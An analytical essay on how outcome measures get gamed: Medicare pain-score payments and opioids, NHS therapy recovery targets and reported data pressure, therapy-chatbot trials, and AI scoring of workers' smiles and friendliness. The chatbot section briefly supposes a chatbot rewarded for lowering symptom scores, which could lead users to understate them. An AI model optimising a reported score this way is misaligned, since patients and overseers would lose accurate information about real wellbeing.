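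A study of Medicare patients did find a small link between pain scores and opioid use. Hospitals at the 75th percentile for the share of patients who said their pain was "always" well controlled had 0.89 percentage points more new opioid use after discharge than hospitals at the 25th percentile, a relative increase of 6%. It is unclear which caused which. Opioids may have relieved pain and so improved the scores, or hospitals that cared most about their scores may have prescribed more.

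CMS cited several studies of individual patients in which those who received more pain medicine were no more satisfied than others, or were less satisfied. But patients in severe pain probably ask for more medicine and also have a worse time in hospital, so these comparisons can make a helpful drug look useless. Comparing patients before and after a change in policy avoids some of this bias. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) found no change in satisfaction after a New York hospital system cut the opioids it prescribed for keyhole hip surgery. Only 25 of the 113 patients had the operation after the cut, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

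### Did payment change anything?

*The role of patient satisfaction in hospitals' medicare reimbursements* (Liu, Gauri and Jindal, 2021) used a stronger design to study the payment scheme itself. It matched similar hospitals and used difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change over the same period in a group that wasn't. For example, if scores rise by 4 points in the first group and 3 in the second, the policy's estimated effect is 1 point.

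Pain management was the only part of patient satisfaction that improved in response to payment. Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021) comments that for pain management the scheme seems to have worked "just fine". Whether it did depends on how hospitals achieved the improvement. Staff may have controlled patients' pain better, perhaps by responding faster or giving more opioids. Hospitals could also have influenced the survey answers directly. One participant in the CMS session complained that staff were not allowed to use the survey's words, such as "control", when talking to patients about pain, a rule that presumably exists to prevent coaching.

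The finding suggests that hospitals responded to the payment on the measure doctors were worried about, which makes it harder to dismiss the doctors' complaint on the ground that the money was trivial. Applying the same method to prescriptions, both when payment began in 2012 and when it ended, would test the complaint much more directly.

### Satisfied patients and death rates

Critics of satisfaction surveys often cite a study by Fenton and colleagues that followed 51,946 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. In the subsample with death records, the most satisfied quarter were also 26% more likely to die over an average of 3.9 years (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Since 3.8% of that subsample died, the difference is very roughly one extra death per 100 people.

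Seriously ill people may rely on and appreciate their doctors more, which would produce this pattern without any harmful treatment. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor. The difference in mortality grew to 44%. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but a questionnaire doesn't record every difference in people's health.

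In a comparison of hospitals, however, those with more satisfied patients had slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Both results can be true, because Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients and looked at deaths, while the other study compared hospitals and looked at readmissions. Fenton and colleagues measured patients' satisfaction with how doctors listened and explained things, and their overall rating of care. Their study is a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof of good care, but it provides little evidence about the opioid epidemic because they didn't analyse pain scores or opioids.

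### What else drove the epidemic

The survey payments came too late to have started the opioid epidemic. According to the American College of Surgeons column, US pharmacies dispensed 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and 97 million in 1997, four years before the Joint Commission's standards and fifteen before the payments. The number has declined since 2013, which was soon after hospitals could first earn money for good pain scores. The payments could still have slowed the decline.

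The column also argues that prescriptions rose no faster after the 2001 standards than before. This means the standards did not start the rise, but it is harder to rule out the wider campaign as a cause. Baker accepts that prescribing appears to have grown faster from 1997, around the time of Campbell's proposal and the veterans' scoring rule. Baker attributes the faster growth to OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone that regulators approved in 1995, and to the aggressive marketing that followed.

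Marketing is the strongest candidate for a main cause. CMS says that sales representatives misled doctors about the risk of addiction and that many doctors believed them. The review *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* also describes an earlier publication, a brief 1980 article in a leading medical journal titled "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics", as a significant catalyst.

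The campaign and the marketing are also hard to separate, because drug companies paid for parts of both. CMS says industry funded the American Pain Society. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse* reports that the Joint Commission's teaching material on pain, and a pain policy from the federation of state medical boards, had industry funding or authors on a drug company's payroll. Companies also cited the fifth vital sign in their sales campaigns. A doctor could see from a pain score of 7 that a patient needed something, and sales representatives had already recommended what to prescribe.

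Later overdose deaths depended less on hospital prescriptions. Papp and Jerry found that their patients with heroin addiction had most often started with prescription opioids and switched because heroin cost about a tenth as much. Illicit fentanyl then caused another wave of deaths. By 2017, prescription opioids were involved in 24.2% of fatal drug overdoses.

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most stays, so they save money by using cheaper drugs. This could also have favoured opioids if they were cheaper than the alternatives. *Mandated report* (2019), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found cheap and expensive options among both opioids and their alternatives, and no clear sign that the payments favoured opioids. It acknowledged that the wish to improve patients' experience might influence doctors more than drug prices do, but did not analyse this.

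### Removing the questions

In April 2016 the American Hospital Association (2016) urged CMS to keep asking patients about pain and publishing the results, but to suspend using those results in payment until it had designed better questions. CMS proposed the suspension that July and confirmed it in November. Pain News Network's *Medicare Drops Pain Questions in Patient Survey* reports that CMS said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions led to overprescribing. According to HealthLeaders, the government said it wanted to remove even the perception of financial pressure.

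| Period | What the survey asked about pain | Did it affect payment? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | Whether staff controlled it and did everything they could | No |
| From 2012 | The same | Yes |
| From fiscal year 2018 (October 2017) | The same | No |
| From January 2018 | Whether staff talked about it | No |
| Later | Nothing | No |

The replacement questions asked how often staff had talked with patients about how much pain they had and how to treat it. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) describes a trial of these questions at 51 hospitals. Patients' answers correlated at 0.39 and 0.42 with their answers about how well staff had controlled their pain. Each new question therefore shared only 15–18% of its variance (the square of the correlation) with the old one, so many patients could report that staff often talked with them about their pain but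 controlled it poorly.

CMS also tested a question on whether staff had explained the possible side effects of pain medicine, and 24% of patients said staff had not. CMS left the question out because its answers were less consistent with those to the other two questions and distinguished less reliably between hospitals. Those are sound statistical reasons for excluding it from a combined score, but it was the question most relevant to the safe use of opioids.

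The U.S. Pain Foundation, which represents people with chronic pain, opposed the change. Its policy director, Cindy Steinberg, said regulators were telling hospitals that what mattered was talking to patients about treating their pain "rather than actually treating their pain", and she predicted unnecessary suffering. CMS later announced it would drop the communication questions too, according to Heartland Daily News.

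Steinberg's objection is strong. The fifth vital sign was an attempt to make doctors notice pain they had been overlooking, and without these questions the national survey can't show whether pain control got worse as hospitals cut back on opioids. Pain News Network describes patients who lost access to opioids and felt abandoned by the health system. The hospitals' original proposal would have met much of Steinberg's concern, because CMS could have kept asking about pain without tying payment to the answers. CMS did this for only about three months before it changed the questions. But publishing the scores would have left some pressure in place, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists worried that it might itself encourage opioid use.

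The Joint Commission kept its pain standards but revised them, and since January 2018 it has pressed hospitals to offer alternatives to opioids and set realistic goals with patients, according to Relias Media's *Revised Standards on Pain Assessment and Management Reflect Concerns About Opioid Epidemic*. The Joint Commission's *R3 Report* (2017) also makes hospital leaders responsible for overseeing both pain care and opioid prescribing. Overseeing both matters because a hospital judged only on its prescriptions could improve its results by leaving people in pain.

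In 2019 Medicare tracked opioid use in its prescription drug plans but still had no similar system for hospitals. One of MedPAC's options was to link patients' later opioid prescriptions to the hospital where they first received the drugs. That would detect continued opioid use, a possible harm of pain treatment that a survey sent within six weeks of discharge is likely to miss.

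## Symptom questionnaires as the score for therapy

The American hospital surveys asked patients how well staff had controlled their pain, whereas NHS Talking Therapies, England's public therapy service for anxiety and depression, asks patients about the symptoms themselves at every session. The service was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023.

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) measures depression. Patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as low mood, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) scores seven symptoms of anxiety in the same way, so its total runs from 0 to 21.

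A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more is a common cut-off for depression. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites an analysis that compared PHQ-9 scores with diagnostic interviews for 44,503 people. The cut-off correctly classified 85% of those with major depression and 85% of those without it. About one in seven people with major depression therefore scores below 10, even when nobody has a particular reason to want a low score.

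### From two scores to a recovery rate

The service counts someone as a clinical case if she scores at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7. It counts her as recovered if she started as a case and finished below both thresholds.

Suppose the woman with the unpaid rent starts therapy with 10 on the PHQ-9 and 7 on the GAD-7, and finishes with 9 and 7. She counts as recovered, although only one of her sixteen answers has changed, by one point. A man whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 12 and whose GAD-7 score falls from 18 to 10 doesn't count as recovered, although his depression score has halved.

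The service therefore also reports reliable improvement, which requires a change larger than the questionnaire's measurement error. *Understanding the psychological therapy treatment outcomes for young adults* gives the minimum as 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. According to *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, the other score must not have reliably worsened. Reliable recovery requires both recovery and reliable improvement.

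| PHQ-9 | GAD-7 | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 9 | 7 → 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 24 → 12 | 18 → 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 16 → 8 | 12 → 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cases like the woman's make up about 5% of recoveries. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance March 2026* (2026) counts 28,245 recoveries, of which 26,713 were reliable and 1,532 were not.

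HSJ's *Flagship talking therapy service hits target for first time* reports that the service set itself a goal of 50% recovery when it launched in 2008, and that this became an official national standard in 2015–16. Pulse's *NHS claims IAPT programme had over 50% ‘recovery’ rate last year* reports that 2017/18 was the first full year above 50%, at 51%. The targets for the end of 2026/27 are 51% for reliable recovery and 69% for reliable improvement, according to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts. In June 2026 the rates were 48.1% and 68.5%, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026).

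### Which patients make a service look good

The choice between these measures affects which patients are worth treating if a service wants better results. Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service*, applied different definitions of success to the records of 7,064 patients at one IAPT service. They defined reliable change more strictly than the NHS does, requiring patients to improve by at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7.

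| Depression at the start | Recovered | Reliably changed on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Much of this is arithmetic. Someone who starts at 10 falls below the threshold by losing one point, while someone who starts at 7 has little room to lose the six points needed for reliable change. A manager therefore has a reason to prefer mild cases if the goal is more recoveries, and severe cases if the goal is more reliable change.

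From April 2018, part of the payment to services depended on outcomes. A service earned nothing for a patient's clinical outcome unless the patient showed reliable improvement, and it earned the full amount only if the patient's scores also fell below the thresholds. Wheeler and colleagues think this favoured severe cases. Their records predate the payments, so they can't show whether services changed whom they treated. But the researchers point out that a service can drift by trial and error towards the patients who bring it success, without anyone planning it.

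*Slaves to the machine*, published by BACP, a professional body for counsellors, describes an anonymous counsellor who had worked mostly with refugees and asylum seekers for ten years. The counsellor was told to stop seeing them because their recovery rates were lowering the service's results. This is one person's account, but it shows how a target can make a service less willing to treat people whose distress has causes that therapy can't remove.

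### The case for measuring at every session

Patients fill in the questionnaires at every session, so if someone stops coming, the service can use their last score. Collecting scores only at the end of treatment would miss these people, who may have been doing worse. NHS England's *Service standards* reports that collecting scores at every session produces outcome data for over 98% of patients who have a course of treatment. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* assumed that the remaining 2% had not improved.

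The scores also help with treatment. A therapist can see within weeks that someone isn't improving, or notice a worrying answer about suicidal thoughts. Publishing every service's results lets managers look for what the better services do differently. Services that gave more sessions on average had higher rates of reliable recovery, which would be odd if the scores mostly reflected how staff filled in the forms.

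But the recovery rate doesn't measure how much of the improvement was due to therapy. People tend to seek help when they feel especially bad, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway. Estimating the effect of treatment requires a comparison group, which routine statistics don't have.

### Pressure to alter the data

Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 IAPT workers in 2019. According to the British Sociological Association (2021), 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data. Staff described managers who encouraged them to coach patients, repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive, or fill in forms for patients who had left.

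One therapist described being told not to upload an extra questionnaire that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the patient could count as recovered. A patient could still have the disorder and score as recovered because the GAD-7 leaves out important symptoms of some disorders. For example, NHS England notes that the GAD-7 doesn't ask about the obsessions and compulsions of OCD, and recommends a separate questionnaire for them. A man who checks his skin for three hours a day could get a low GAD-7 score while his main problem continues.

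About 270 of the survey's 650 respondents (41%) reported such requests, which is good evidence that the requests happened but weak evidence of how common they were. The British Sociological Association's account omits the response rate and how Cotton recruited her respondents, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about working conditions. Being asked to alter data is also different from altering it, and "data" here included attendance as well as symptoms.

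Dalton (2021), in *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims*, reports that Claire Murdoch, then NHS England's mental health director, replied that patients give their views on the service when the therapist isn't present. That answers the allegation of coaching on satisfaction forms, provided staff follow the rule. These confidential forms have very low completion rates, however, according to OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on health records. Therapists do see the symptom scores and discuss them with patients. A patient who likes her therapist and has watched her scores fall on a chart may not want to report a higher one.

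Patients' final scores could be a better test of manipulation than another staff survey. If staff repeat questionnaires until patients pass, unusually many patients should finish with exactly 9 on the PHQ-9 or 7 on the GAD-7, the highest passing scores, and unusually few should finish just above them. Real improvement should not make scores cluster there.

### People who leave and people who relapse

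The recovery rate covers only referrals that finished a course of treatment, meaning at least two sessions. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2024-25* counts 1.81 million referrals, of which 1.21 million reached the service and 670,419 finished a course. Of the finished referrals that did not start below the thresholds, 50.5% recovered. If about 4% started below them, as in March 2026, there were roughly 325,000 recoveries, or 27% of the referrals that reached the service.

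Critics quoted in PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* argue that leaving people out in this way makes the service look better than it is. But the lower figure makes it look worse than it is, because some people need only an assessment and advice, or are referred elsewhere. The official rate also includes many dropouts, since someone who gives up after two sessions counts as having finished.

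The lack of data on relapse is a bigger gap. PoliticsHome reports that the NHS doesn't require services to follow patients up after treatment, and several don't. Paul Atkinson, a psychotherapist, suspects the results after six months would be "pretty awful", but he concedes nobody knows. About one in five patients in the records that Wheeler and colleagues analysed had been referred before, which suggests returning is common but doesn't give a relapse rate.

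### Chatbots judged by the same questionnaires

Researchers use similar questionnaires to test therapy chatbots, usually with a comparison group. In 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, Therabot. They assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The Therabot group got daily prompts to use the chatbot for four weeks and could keep using it without prompts for another four.

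Therabot users' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks, according to CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary from a Dartmouth research centre. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by 51% on average. That drop is measured from users' own starting point, so it overstates Therabot's effect if people on the waiting list also improved. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, so the results are for a chatbot supervised by humans.

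Comparing a therapy chatbot only with a waiting list can't show whether the therapy itself matters. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a purpose-built chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. The 147 participants were adults not in psychiatric treatment, and the trial lasted three weeks with no follow-up. The table shows differences from the untreated group in standard deviations.

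| Measure | Therapy chatbot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression (a second scale) | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Wellbeing (higher is better) | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the two PHQ-9 results were statistically significant. The therapy chatbot did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure, but with 44 and 60 people in those groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage. Only 39% of the therapy group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The researchers kept people in their assigned groups for the main analysis so that the results included those who gave up.

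A longer trial used a more demanding comparison, face-to-face group therapy. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Anat Schoshani and colleagues gave distressed university students a chatbot for 12 weeks. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that these students ended with lower anxiety than those in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the researchers still see such chatbots mainly as an addition to other care or an early form of help.

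The combined evidence is less certain than these trials suggest. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found an average reduction in depression of 0.46 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10, so it includes zero. The reported p-value of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with that interval. Results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find a large benefit or none. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

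### Could participants just be polite?

Participants in a trial may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Drug trials limit this with placebo pills, but people know whether they have spent three weeks talking to a chatbot. Chatbot users may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. People on a waiting list may feel disappointed, or may not want to report progress before their treatment starts.

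It wouldn't take much. If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have a standard deviation of 5 points, an effect of 0.47 is

0.47 × 5 ≈ 2.4 points.

Marking two or three of the nine answers one step too low produces a difference of that size, though the average participant would have to do this to explain the whole effect. Comparing two chatbots removes some of this problem, since both groups have a reason to be polite. A general wish to please should lower every scale by a similar amount. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the second depression scale changed at most about half as much as the PHQ-9. This is some evidence against politeness as the explanation, but it also makes the benefit less certain.

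The risk is probably greater when the chatbot asks the questions. A user who has grown fond of it may not want to tell it that its help isn't working, or may expect more exercises if she scores high. On the other hand, a chatbot might get franker answers than a therapist, as the animated interviewer did when people believed it was automated. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to answer in the chat or on a separate form that the chatbot can't access. If scores fell more in the chat group, the difference would be an estimate of how much users were understating their symptoms to the chatbot.

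None of these trials found signs of masking, and nothing suggests that anyone trained the chatbots to lower the scores. The positive results seem to mean that many participants felt somewhat better for some weeks, so reported symptoms are worth measuring. But the trials can't show whether the scores would stay informative if developers rewarded a chatbot for reducing them.

### Satisfaction, sessions and the bond with a chatbot

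Companies can collect satisfaction ratings and counts of completed sessions without running a trial. Researchers also measure the therapeutic alliance, the bond and sense of shared purpose between a patient and a therapist. Therabot users rated their alliance with it at 3.59 on average, which CTBH describes as comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy. They were also highly satisfied. Neither result shows that they were less depressed, so it matters how their symptoms compared with those of people on the waiting list.

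Measuring the alliance may still be useful to researchers. In the student trial, those who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot used it more and improved more. But the students reported both the bond and the symptoms themselves, and someone who feels better may credit the chatbot. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier chatbot made people more attached to it without improving their emotional health, so a stronger bond isn't enough by itself.

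Session counts are easy to inflate. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early chatbot from their company, Spring Health, on 125 people who received an incentive to use it for about an hour a week. Their hours of use can't show how many would have continued without the incentive. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT was 23 percentage points ahead on completed sessions, but the two groups' PHQ-9 scores were almost the same.

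## Service workers judged on looking cheerful

A therapy service wants its patients' symptoms to improve and uses a questionnaire to measure them, but a restaurant or an airline often wants the cheerful expression itself. Customers enjoy a warm greeting whether or not the waiter means it, so a convincing fake smile can satisfy his employer. The fake smile is a problem for anyone who cares how the waiter feels, or who takes it as a sign that he is fine.

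### How a job teaches masking

The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labor in *The Managed Heart* (1983) to describe managing one's feelings as part of a paid job. She studied flight attendants, who had to be warm, and bill collectors, who often had to be cold. In her account, such workers deal with the public in person or by voice and have to produce a feeling in someone else. Emotional labor differs from ordinary politeness because the employer uses training and supervision to control how workers handle their own feelings.

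Display rules are a job's requirements about which feelings to show and which to hide. A worker can follow them by surface acting, changing only the expression, or by deep acting, changing the feeling so that the right expression follows. A flight attendant facing an abusive passenger is surface acting if she forces a smile, and deep acting if she calms herself by thinking that he is probably afraid of flying. Surface acting includes both the expressive suppression that Gross studied in the laboratory and faking feelings one doesn't have. Deep acting often relies on reappraisal. Sometimes workers need neither, because they already feel what the job requires.

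The wording of the rule may affect which method people use. *Emotional labor, job satisfaction, and retention among home care workers in Taiwan* cites research in which positive display rules predicted deep acting, while negative ones were associated with surface acting. If wording does have this effect, telling staff to be welcoming may do less harm than telling them never to look annoyed.

Hochschild worried about deep acting too, because someone who summons feelings for her employer all day may lose track of which feelings are her own. Later researchers have mostly measured exhaustion and job satisfaction, which don't directly test that worry.

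### What customers and managers can reward

Customers base tips and ratings on what they see, and a supervisor listening to a call hears only the agent's voice. If a contented waitress and a grieving one smile equally well, they earn the same tips, but the grieving one works harder for them and loses money if she stops pretending.

People can sometimes tell when cheerfulness is faked, which gives workers a reason to try to feel it, a practice called deep acting. According to *Understanding Emotional Labor Dynamics in Participant Sport Service*, customers respond well to deep acting, and their positive feedback helps employees recover from the effort.

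Some employers want to tie pay to such behaviour more systematically. Truthout's *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers’ Every Move*, an investigation by the news organisation Capital & Main, describes a restaurant in Albany, New York, where workers earn points for completed tasks. The points can determine bonuses and promotions, and the co-founder also wants to score customer service.

### Exhaustion without a drop in performance

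*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 494 correlations from 95 studies. It covered surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance, a mismatch between what workers feel and what the job requires them to show.

| Outcome | Correlation with surface acting and emotion-rule dissonance |
|---|---|
| Impaired wellbeing | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Job attitudes | −0.24 to −0.40 |
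| Performance | −0.05 to −0.20 |

If surface acting and wellbeing are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 to 0.48 means that a worker who does more surface acting than average has a 63–66% chance of also having worse wellbeing than average, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Her chance of performing better than average is 44–48%, so a manager who looks only at performance would see little sign that anything is wrong.

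Another meta-analysis, *A Meta‐Analytic Structural Model of Dispositonal Affectivity and Emotional Labor*, covers 116 studies and reports a similar pattern. Surface acting went with lower job satisfaction and more exhaustion, but not with worse performance. Deep acting went with higher satisfaction, less exhaustion and better performance. Hülsheger and Schewe found mostly weak links for deep acting, so its benefits are less certain than the harms of surface acting.

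The harm may also extend beyond work. *Persona-mediated dissociation*, a paper on sex workers that reviews the wider research, describes a recent meta-analysis in which surface acting was associated with depression, anxiety and insomnia. Deep acting showed no consistent link with poor mental health.

Not everyone accepts this ranking. Humphrey (2023) considered the consequences for employees still uncertain and pooled 175 studies in *Emotional labor and employee outcomes*. *A study on the structural relationship between emotional labor, job burnout*, which examines Korean office workers, cites Humphrey's work as linking deep acting to more emotional fatigue. It also cites research linking surface acting to less fatigue, perhaps because a quick fake smile takes less effort than talking oneself into a feeling. Culture may also matter. In North American samples, display rules led to more burnout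 through surface acting, but the pattern differed in Asian samples.

### Getting closer to cause

QIC-WD's *Emotional Labor*, a guide for child welfare agencies, cautions that the meta-analyses show associations, not causes. Exhaustion could lead to surface acting, since a tired waiter feels less cheerful and has to fake more. Rude customers could cause both, as could a gloomy temperament, which may make a person feel worse in any job and give her more to hide. Many studies also rely on workers to report both their acting and their exhaustion, so someone in a bad mood may exaggerate both. Surveys of current staff miss anyone who has already quit.

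Diary studies deal with some of these problems. Pinkawa and Dörfel (2024) discuss research using ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short questions repeatedly during their ordinary days. Researchers can compare a waitress's evening after a shift full of faked smiles with her evening after an easier shift, so her temperament can't explain the difference. *Persona-mediated dissociation* reports that in such studies surface acting fairly reliably undermined recovery after work, while deep acting helped inconsistently. Unusually rude customers could still have caused both the faking and the bad evening.

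*Display Rules Versus Display Autonomy* (Goldberg and Grandey, 2007) tested the effect of display rules in a simulated call centre, where participants took orders from the same customers over three calls. Some were told to be enthusiastic and hide their frustration, while others could express themselves as they liked. Those given the rule reported more exhaustion afterwards and made more errors on the order form. Surface acting, but not deep acting, accounted for the extra exhaustion. These results make it hard to explain the link between faking and exhaustion as just tired workers faking more, though three calls can't show what years of this do to a person.

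### When the cheerfulness is real

The experiment also supports a common reply to Hochschild, that the harm comes from lacking a choice and not from being friendly. Many people like their customers and would greet them warmly without a rule requiring it. *Investigating the relationship between emotional labor levels, job satisfaction, and burnout*, a study of nurse academics, found that those who expressed feelings they really had reported less burnout. Surface acting was associated with more burnout, and deep acting was unrelated to it. These are correlations too, and people who aren't burnt out presumably have more good feelings to express.

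The wider evidence on job satisfaction is mixed. *The effect of health professionals’ perceptions of organizational impediments on emotional labor* reports that Hochschild's study of Delta flight attendants linked emotional labor to stress, headaches and lower satisfaction, but it also lists several studies that found a positive link with satisfaction. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "emotional labor" covers both the attendant who forces a smile and the one who enjoys company.

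I think the reply is right about many workers, but cheerfulness is still a poor measure of how staff feel, because a manager who rewards smiles can't tell from a smile whether a worker is surface acting, deep acting or happy. Deep acting also carries the risk Gross saw in reappraisal. An attendant who persuades herself that every abusive passenger is frightened may never report one who should be banned.

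### Software that scores smiles and greetings

Aeon, Japan's largest supermarket operator, introduced software in July 2024 that scores employees' smiles. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully... Used in Employee Training*, the system evaluates more than 450 areas of the face and the volume, pronunciation and pitch of the voice, then gives a score out of 100. It stores the scores daily, and Aeon planned to give certificates to staff who did well in training.

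Employees in a trial practised with it for 30 seconds a day, and after three months they greeted customers properly and with a smile 1.6 times as often as before. The Express Tribune's *Japanese supermarket uses AI to measure employee smiles* reports that the trial covered eight stores and about 3,400 employees, and describes the gain as "up to" 1.6 times. Neither report mentions comparison stores or any measure of how the employees felt. The trial is also weak evidence about constant monitoring, because brief daily practice is much less demanding than having every customer interaction scored.

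In February 2026, Burger King was testing an assistant called Patty, built on an OpenAI model, in the headsets of staff at 500 US restaurants. According to Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI to Make Sure Human Employees Say*, the company had asked franchise owners and customers how to measure friendliness, and settled on phrases such as "please", "thank you" and "welcome to Burger King". Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests AI headsets that will know if employees say ‘welcome’*, quotes the company as saying the system was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts".

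Dante Vasquez, who took drive-thru orders in Niagara Falls, New York, gave Capital & Main a different account. A screen in front of him showed a friendliness score for each conversation. Green boxes marked greetings such as "Good morning!", and red boxes marked points lost for things like saying "um". Managers told the crew to stay above 70%, and Vasquez said workers with low scores lost shifts. He became so good at speaking the way the system rewarded that customers asked whether he was a bot. Later the system also scored "warmth". When he asked how it worked, his district manager told him to talk "like a warm blanket". He found the experience degrading and quit in August.

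This is a Goodhart failure even by the company's own standard, because the score was supposed to track friendliness, and a man who scored well no longer sounded human to the people he was serving. The company also taught masking about as directly as possible, with a score, a target and a penalty.

Vasquez is one worker, and others spoke to Capital & Main anonymously. But the reporters also reviewed training material and pictures of the dashboard that showed individual conversations marked for tone, which is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance. Burger King told them the features were meant to celebrate good service and help managers coach their teams. It has since disabled both "for further improvements" but would not say when. Workers said the monitoring was active through August.

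Call centres use similar tools for tone coaching. The software monitors an agent's voice and prompts her to slow down or sound more sympathetic. This could help a new agent who doesn't realise she sounds abrupt. But if an agent sounds flat because a caller has just insulted her, the prompt is in effect an instruction to surface act when that is hardest.

### Making angry callers sound calm

SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, uses AI to make angry customers' voices sound less frightening to the worker, rather than changing the worker's expression. The project was still in development in 2024, under the name "Emotion Canceling" (SoftBank, 2024). The company began selling it as SoftVoice on 2 February 2026. Mynavi News' *怒り声→怖くない声にAI変換、ソフトバンクの“カスハラ”対策「SoftVoice」* (2026) gives the price as 50,000 yen a month for ten users.

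The agent presses a button during a call, and the software makes the caller's voice sound calmer in real time. It adjusts features such as pitch and intensity but keeps the words. If a caller becomes abusive or won't hang up, the agent can ask a manager to approve an automated warning, which comes in three levels of severity.

SoftBank built it to deal with *kasuhara*, a Japanese abbreviation for customer harassment. From October 2026, Japanese law requires employers to take measures against such harassment.

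The Japan News' *SoftBank Launches AI Service for Call Centers That Converts Harsh Customer Voices* (2026) reports that pilot trials "reduced employees' mental burdens by over 30%". The trial that Mynavi News describes measured something else. About 300 people, some of whom had never worked on the phones, rated how angry the caller sounded on a seven-point scale. The average fell from 6.5 to 4.2, a drop of

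(6.5 − 4.2) / 6.5 ≈ 35%.

In the trial, converted voices sounded less angry, though still moderately so, but the results don't show how agents feel after a day of listening to them. The newspaper nevertheless presented a rating of callers' voices as a finding about how employees feel. SoftBank (2026) is more careful, and says the results suggest that the system can reduce employees' stress. That is plausible, since being shouted at is unpleasant and the software removes much of the shouting.

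Whether SoftVoice counts as a failure depends on whose distress it is supposed to reduce. Suppose the woman with the unpaid rent calls her letting agency and shouts, because it has charged her a late fee twice:

| | The caller | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of distress | The double charge, which remains | The shouting, which the software softens |
| Felt distress | Unchanged by the software | Probably lower |
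| Expressed distress | As loud as before, but the agent hears a calmer version | Probably less to hide |

For the agent, SoftVoice is nearly the opposite of masking, because it weakens a cause of her distress before it reaches her and leaves her less to suppress when the job requires her to stay polite. She also decides when to switch it on, which gives her some of the autonomy that Vasquez lacked. SoftVoice works if the aim is to protect agents and they do feel better.

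The software does nothing directly for the caller. She hasn't hidden her anger, but the agent who could cancel the double charge hears less of it. The agent still hears her words, but may not realize how much the charge matters to her and might put her problem behind someone else's. However, an agent who isn't bracing against a shout may listen better and fix the charge sooner. SoftBank says its tests found no measurable harm to call quality or handling times, but a call can take the usual time without the charge being cancelled.

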